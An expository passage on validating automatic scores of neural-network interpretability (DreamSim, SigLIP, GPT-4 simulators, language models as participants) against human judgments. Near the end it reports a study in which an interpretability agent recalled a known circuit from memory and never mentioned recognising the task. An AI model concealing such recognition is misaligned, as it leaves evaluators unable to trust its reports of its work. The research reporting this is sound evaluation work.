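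Researchers can prepare by writing the analysis before collecting any answers and running it on simulated data. They simulate a thousand studies with plausible differences between participants and between features, add an effect of the size that would matter, and count how often the analysis finds it. This gives an estimate of the power, even for designs that no simple formula covers. Repeating the simulation with no effect shows how often the analysis finds one that isn't there. If that happens in far more than 5% of the simulated studies, the analysis is probably treating answers from the same person as independent.

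## Deciding when automatic scoring can replace people

Paying people to judge every neuron in every network is too expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues' comparison of nine image models cost at least $12,000 and covered 767 neurons. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) estimate that testing 70 million neurons in 835 models the same way would cost more than a billion dollars. Software can score them all, but researchers who want to use its scores as evidence about people have to show that the scores match people's answers to the same question.

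### Deleting words

Nguyen (2018) ran an early check of this kind in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*. Several explanation methods picked out the words that most influenced a classifier's label for a text. The automatic measure, a form of the erasure described earlier, deleted those words one at a time, most important first, and averaged the fall in the classifier's probability for its label. A larger fall meant a better score. Workers on the crowdsourcing platform CrowdFlower saw the same words highlighted in the text and guessed the label. Five workers judged each explanation, and Nguyen collected 15,300 judgements.

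Nguyen calls the correlations between automatic scores and workers' performance moderate. The highest was 0.37, for film reviews that the classifier had wrongly labelled negative. For one group of correctly classified newsgroup posts, the correlation was −0.16, so workers did slightly worse with explanations that had better automatic scores.

Some of this weakness is noise, because the share of five workers who guess correctly is a very rough figure. But the two measures can also differ for good reason. For example, the classifier confidently assigned an email from the atheism newsgroup to the Christianity newsgroup because of words such as "thank" and "discussions". Deleting a few of these words changed the label, so the explanation got a good automatic score. Workers guessed the classifier's label wrong because they saw that the email was about atheism.

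The automatic and human measures agreed better when scores were averaged for each method, though not fully. On film reviews, randomly chosen words did far worse than everything else on both measures, and LIME with few samples did worse than the three best methods, but the order of those three differed. On newsgroup posts, deleting one word at a time did slightly better than using gradients on the automatic measure, but workers guessed 74% of labels correctly with deletion and 79% with gradients.

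Biessmann and Refiano (2021) were more pessimistic in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning*. Their automatic measures gave no clear ranking of explanation methods and did not reflect what mattered to people.

### Measuring image similarity

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel automated the forced choice between two photographs. Their program uses DreamSim, an image-similarity measure whose developers tuned it on people's judgements of which pictures look alike. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a new photograph q and a set of reference images E. The program's probability of choosing correctly is

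p = σ(α · [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻) − s(q⁻, E⁺) + s(q⁻, E⁻)])

where + marks images that activate the neuron strongly and − marks images that activate it weakly. The function σ converts any number into a probability, and α controls how quickly the probability rises. A neuron's score is the average of p over 20 trials. The researchers fitted only α to human data, using 5% of the neurons that people had already scored.

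| Comparison with people | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Averages for nine models in 14 conditions | 0.98 |
| Individual neurons | 0.80 |
| New neurons that the program rated easiest or hardest | 0.85 |

The first figure is less impressive than it looks. Two of the models appear in several conditions each, and differences in difficulty between those conditions probably spread out the scores, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. In the standard test, by contrast, people's scores for the nine models were all close to 80%.

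The second figure is about as high as it could be. Each human score is an average of about 30 answers, so the measured score of a neuron with a true score of 80% is typically off by seven percentage points. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that this noise would limit even a perfect predictor to a correlation of 0.82 with the human scores.

For the third, they scored neurons that nobody had tested, picked the 42 highest and 42 lowest in each of two models, and then recruited 236 people on MTurk. Choosing extremes raises the correlation, but the program made its predictions before the people answered, and the people's average scores were close to those predictions.

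The program then scored all 835 models. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. The nine-model study was too small to show this trend. The new result is reliable only if the program works as well on the hundreds of models that people never tested as it did on those nine.

A program that agrees with people on this test also reproduces the test's flaw. If the strongly activating references are uninformative and resemble both new photographs equally, two terms in the formula cancel, leaving s(q⁻, E⁻) − s(q⁺, E⁻). This is positive whenever the new brick wall looks more like the old brick walls than the other new photograph does, so the program can use the same elimination shortcut as participants. A high score therefore doesn't prove that anyone could say what the neuron responds to.

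### Predicting activations from a description

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the scoring of written descriptions of neurons. GPT-4 read texts that strongly activated a neuron in the older model GPT-2 and wrote a description of that neuron. A language model then used only this description to predict the neuron's activation on each word or word fragment in other texts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

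Human contractors also wrote descriptions. According to OpenAI's post of the same title, GPT-4's descriptions were worse than people's and mostly scored poorly. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give an average score of 0.147 for one layer. They also report two checks of the scoring. People preferred descriptions with higher scores, which makes it unlikely that the simulator was responding to a code meaningless to readers. But the simulator was still worse than people, so a low score could result from a poor simulation rather than a poor description.

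Newer systems have surpassed GPT-4's descriptions. Atkinson and Feucht report that, in a test on artificial neurons whose correct descriptions were known, human judges slightly preferred MAIA's descriptions to those written by people. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) extended automatic description to the features of sparse autoencoders.

The research group EleutherAI has also questioned the score, using the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, but it can still get a high correlation. The correlation would be lower over all text, but Bills and colleagues' more encouraging scores come from a mix of strongly activating and random texts, in which "stop" may hardly appear in other contexts. The mixed samples of photographs described earlier had the same weakness.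 EleutherAI suggests asking a language model whether whole passages contain the feature instead, which also needs less computation.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons more strictly. They checked whether each neuron was active on all the texts that fitted its description and on no others, and whether changing the neuron had the effect the description implied. Even GPT-4's most confident descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons had little of the causal effect those descriptions implied.

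### Language models as participants

Other studies openly use a language model in place of a participant. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, mentioned earlier, checked simulated participants against Hase and Bansal's human scores. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, compared a language model with 16 people on two sparse autoencoder features. Both the people and the model had to work out what a feature responded to, then predict how active it would be in different parts of new photographs. The people saw the photographs, while the model read captions describing the parts.

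Across 14 photographs, the model's accuracy had a correlation of 0.62 with people's, with a 95% interval from 0.13 (almost no relationship) to 0.87 (a very strong one). The survey covered only two features, so it can't show whether the same features are hard for the model and for people to understand.

The model was more accurate than the average person on both features. Its predictions had a correlation with the actual activations of 0.66 for "branches" and 0.88 for "water", compared with 0.51 and 0.63 for people. Reporting the model's scores as a measure of human understanding would therefore overstate that understanding. Simulated participants may also be unaffected by things that confuse people. For example, a model unaffected by distracting saliency maps would not have shown the loss of accuracy seen among Shen and Huang's workers.

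Chiaburu and colleagues also compared this score with six common measures of autoencoders, across 27 combinations of autoencoder, image model and dataset. Only three pairs of measures had correlations stronger than 0.6, and two of those had the opposite sign from the one expected. Two scores that both closely matched people's judgments would also match each other, so most of these measures can't be good substitutes for people.

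### Whether the ranking of methods stayed the same

Before their crowd study of five description methods, Oikarinen and colleagues scored the methods automatically, using SigLIP to decide which photographs fitted each description. They say that the methods' ranking "remained stable" when people replaced SigLIP, and take this as evidence that SigLIP's scores are reliable. The ranking was identical on ViT-B-16. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, using the workers' labels with the uniform prior.

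| Method | SigLIP's score | Rank | Workers' score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.241 | 1 | 0.178 | 1 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 2 | 0.150 | 3 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 3 | 0.126 | 4 |
| DnD | 0.153 | 4 | 0.158 | 2 |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 5 | 0.122 | 5 |

SigLIP's ranking has the same winner as the workers' ranking, but DnD rises from fourth to second. Two of the ten pairs of methods change places. A random ordering of the five methods would agree with the workers' ranking at least this well 12% of the time.

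DnD's lead over CLIP-Dissect among the workers is tiny compared with its uncertainty, so that swap in rank could be due to chance. The swap with INVERT is harder to attribute to chance. INVERT led by 0.033 in SigLIP's scoring, but DnD led by 0.032 among the workers, which is about two standard errors. SigLIP's scores may be too low for DnD's free-form phrases, or the workers may have missed objects when INVERT's description was an unfamiliar ImageNet category. The study's data can't show which explanation is right, and the two methods are practically tied when SigLIP also supplies the prior.

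An automatic scorer can identify the best method and still rank the others unreliably, because their scores are closer together. SigLIP scored Linear Explanations 0.051 above the second-best method, but the second and third methods were only 0.004 apart. An error of 0.03 in any one method's score would not change the winner but could easily reorder the others. The standard errors of SigLIP's scores were only 0.002 for most methods, but they reflect the choice of neurons and don't include SigLIP's mistakes. Scoring more neurons would reduce the standard errors without correcting those mistakes.

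### When the judge shares the method's errors

Linear Explanations used SigLIP to help choose its descriptions. Suppose SigLIP labels many other blue birds as blue jays, and a neuron responds to all blue birds. The neuron's responses match SigLIP's "blue jay" labels well, so Linear Explanations chooses that description. SigLIP then scores the description using the same wrong labels, so the score is high. People who know the birds would score it much lower.

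The results are consistent with some bias of this kind. On ViT-B-16, Linear Explanations scored 61% higher than CLIP-Dissect when SigLIP did the scoring, but only 23% higher when workers did it and the uniform prior was used. Random label noise should lower both methods' scores by roughly the same proportion, so it shouldn't shrink the lead much. The workers' figures are uncertain enough that chance could explain part of the difference. Linear Explanations still came first with the workers, so the shared labels don't fully explain its win.

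DreamSim, the image-similarity program, may have a milder form of this problem. It builds on vision networks trained in a similar way to CLIP, and CLIP models are among the models it ranks. It helps to use a judge from a different family, as Colin and colleagues did when they rescored their descriptions with six other models. But this doesn't guarantee independence, because models from different developers often make the same mistakes.

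### When the answer key is unreliable

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) reports further problems with a system that does much of an interpretability researcher's work. The system, built on Claude Opus 4.1, explains circuits, which are groups of components in a language model that together carry out a task. It ran its own experiments on each component, and GPT-5 judged whether its explanations matched those that human experts had published for six circuits. The experts were not crowdworkers, but the same problems can arise whenever researchers use human answers to score software.

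The system seemed competitive with the experts, but the comparison had several faults:

- Some of the published answers were doubtful. Experts had described one component as attending to the previous word or word fragment. In 150 ordinary texts, it attended most to the previous one only 42% of the time.
- The score ignored how the system reached its answer. A simpler version that received fixed results and ran no experiments did about as well.
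- Claude could list the components of one well-known circuit from memory, and GPT-5 also showed signs of remembering it. During the analysis, Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task.

To test how much memory mattered, Haklay and colleagues mixed shuffled data into the experimental results. The system's accuracy barely fell until the shuffled data made up more than 70% of the mix, and then it dropped sharply. The sharp drop shows that the system used the experimental results. Its resistance to smaller amounts of noise could come from memory or from detecting the pattern despite the noise.

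The researchers also proposed a measure that needs no published answers. They swapped the weights of two attention heads, components that control which earlier words the model draws on, and measured how much its output changed. If two heads do the same job, the change should be small. Groups of heads that scored well on this measure tended to match the experts' groups in four of five tasks, with rank correlations from 0.32 to 0.74. In the fifth, the correlation was 0.03. The researchers call the measure a proof of concept.

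A language model may have seen a public dataset of workers' descriptions during training, so a test on that dataset could measure memorization rather than judgment. Researchers who want to validate a model as a judge should collect some new human answers.

### From a human-labelled sample to automatic scores

Suppose a researcher wants to score 10,000 features automatically. People can first score a sample, which shows where the automatic score is good enough.

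1. Choose a human test that could support the claim. If the claim is that a description fits a feature, workers should label photographs. Ratings of the description won't do.
2. Draw the sample from everything the automatic score will cover, including features it rates badly. Oikarinen and colleagues' study can't show whether SigLIP was right about the methods it rated worst, because workers never scored them.
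3. Fit any adjustable settings on one part of the sample and test the score on the rest. If the correlation with people is 0.80 across 100 features, the 95% interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.86. It also helps to estimate how well one group of workers predicts another, since no substitute can be expected to do much better.
4. Check agreement at the level of the claim. Good agreement on the averages of whole models doesn't show that the score works for single features. For rankings, measure how far the automatic and human scores typically differ, and treat smaller gaps between methods as ties.
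5. Score the remaining features automatically, and keep sending a few random ones to people.

An automatic score has to be checked against human data again when the conditions change. A score validated on single neurons may fail on sparse autoencoder features, and one validated on classifiers trained with labels may fail on models trained without them. A new question also needs new human data. The image-similarity program predicts how well people choose between extreme photographs, but that is weak evidence of whether they could find a fault in the model.

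Researchers should also test with people again if they start training models to get a high automatic score, as Zimmermann and colleagues hope to do with a version of their score. Training could make a network's features easier to understand, but it could also produce features whose images DreamSim rates as similar and people don't. The score would rise in both cases, so researchers would have to run the forced-choice test with new participants to find out which had happened.
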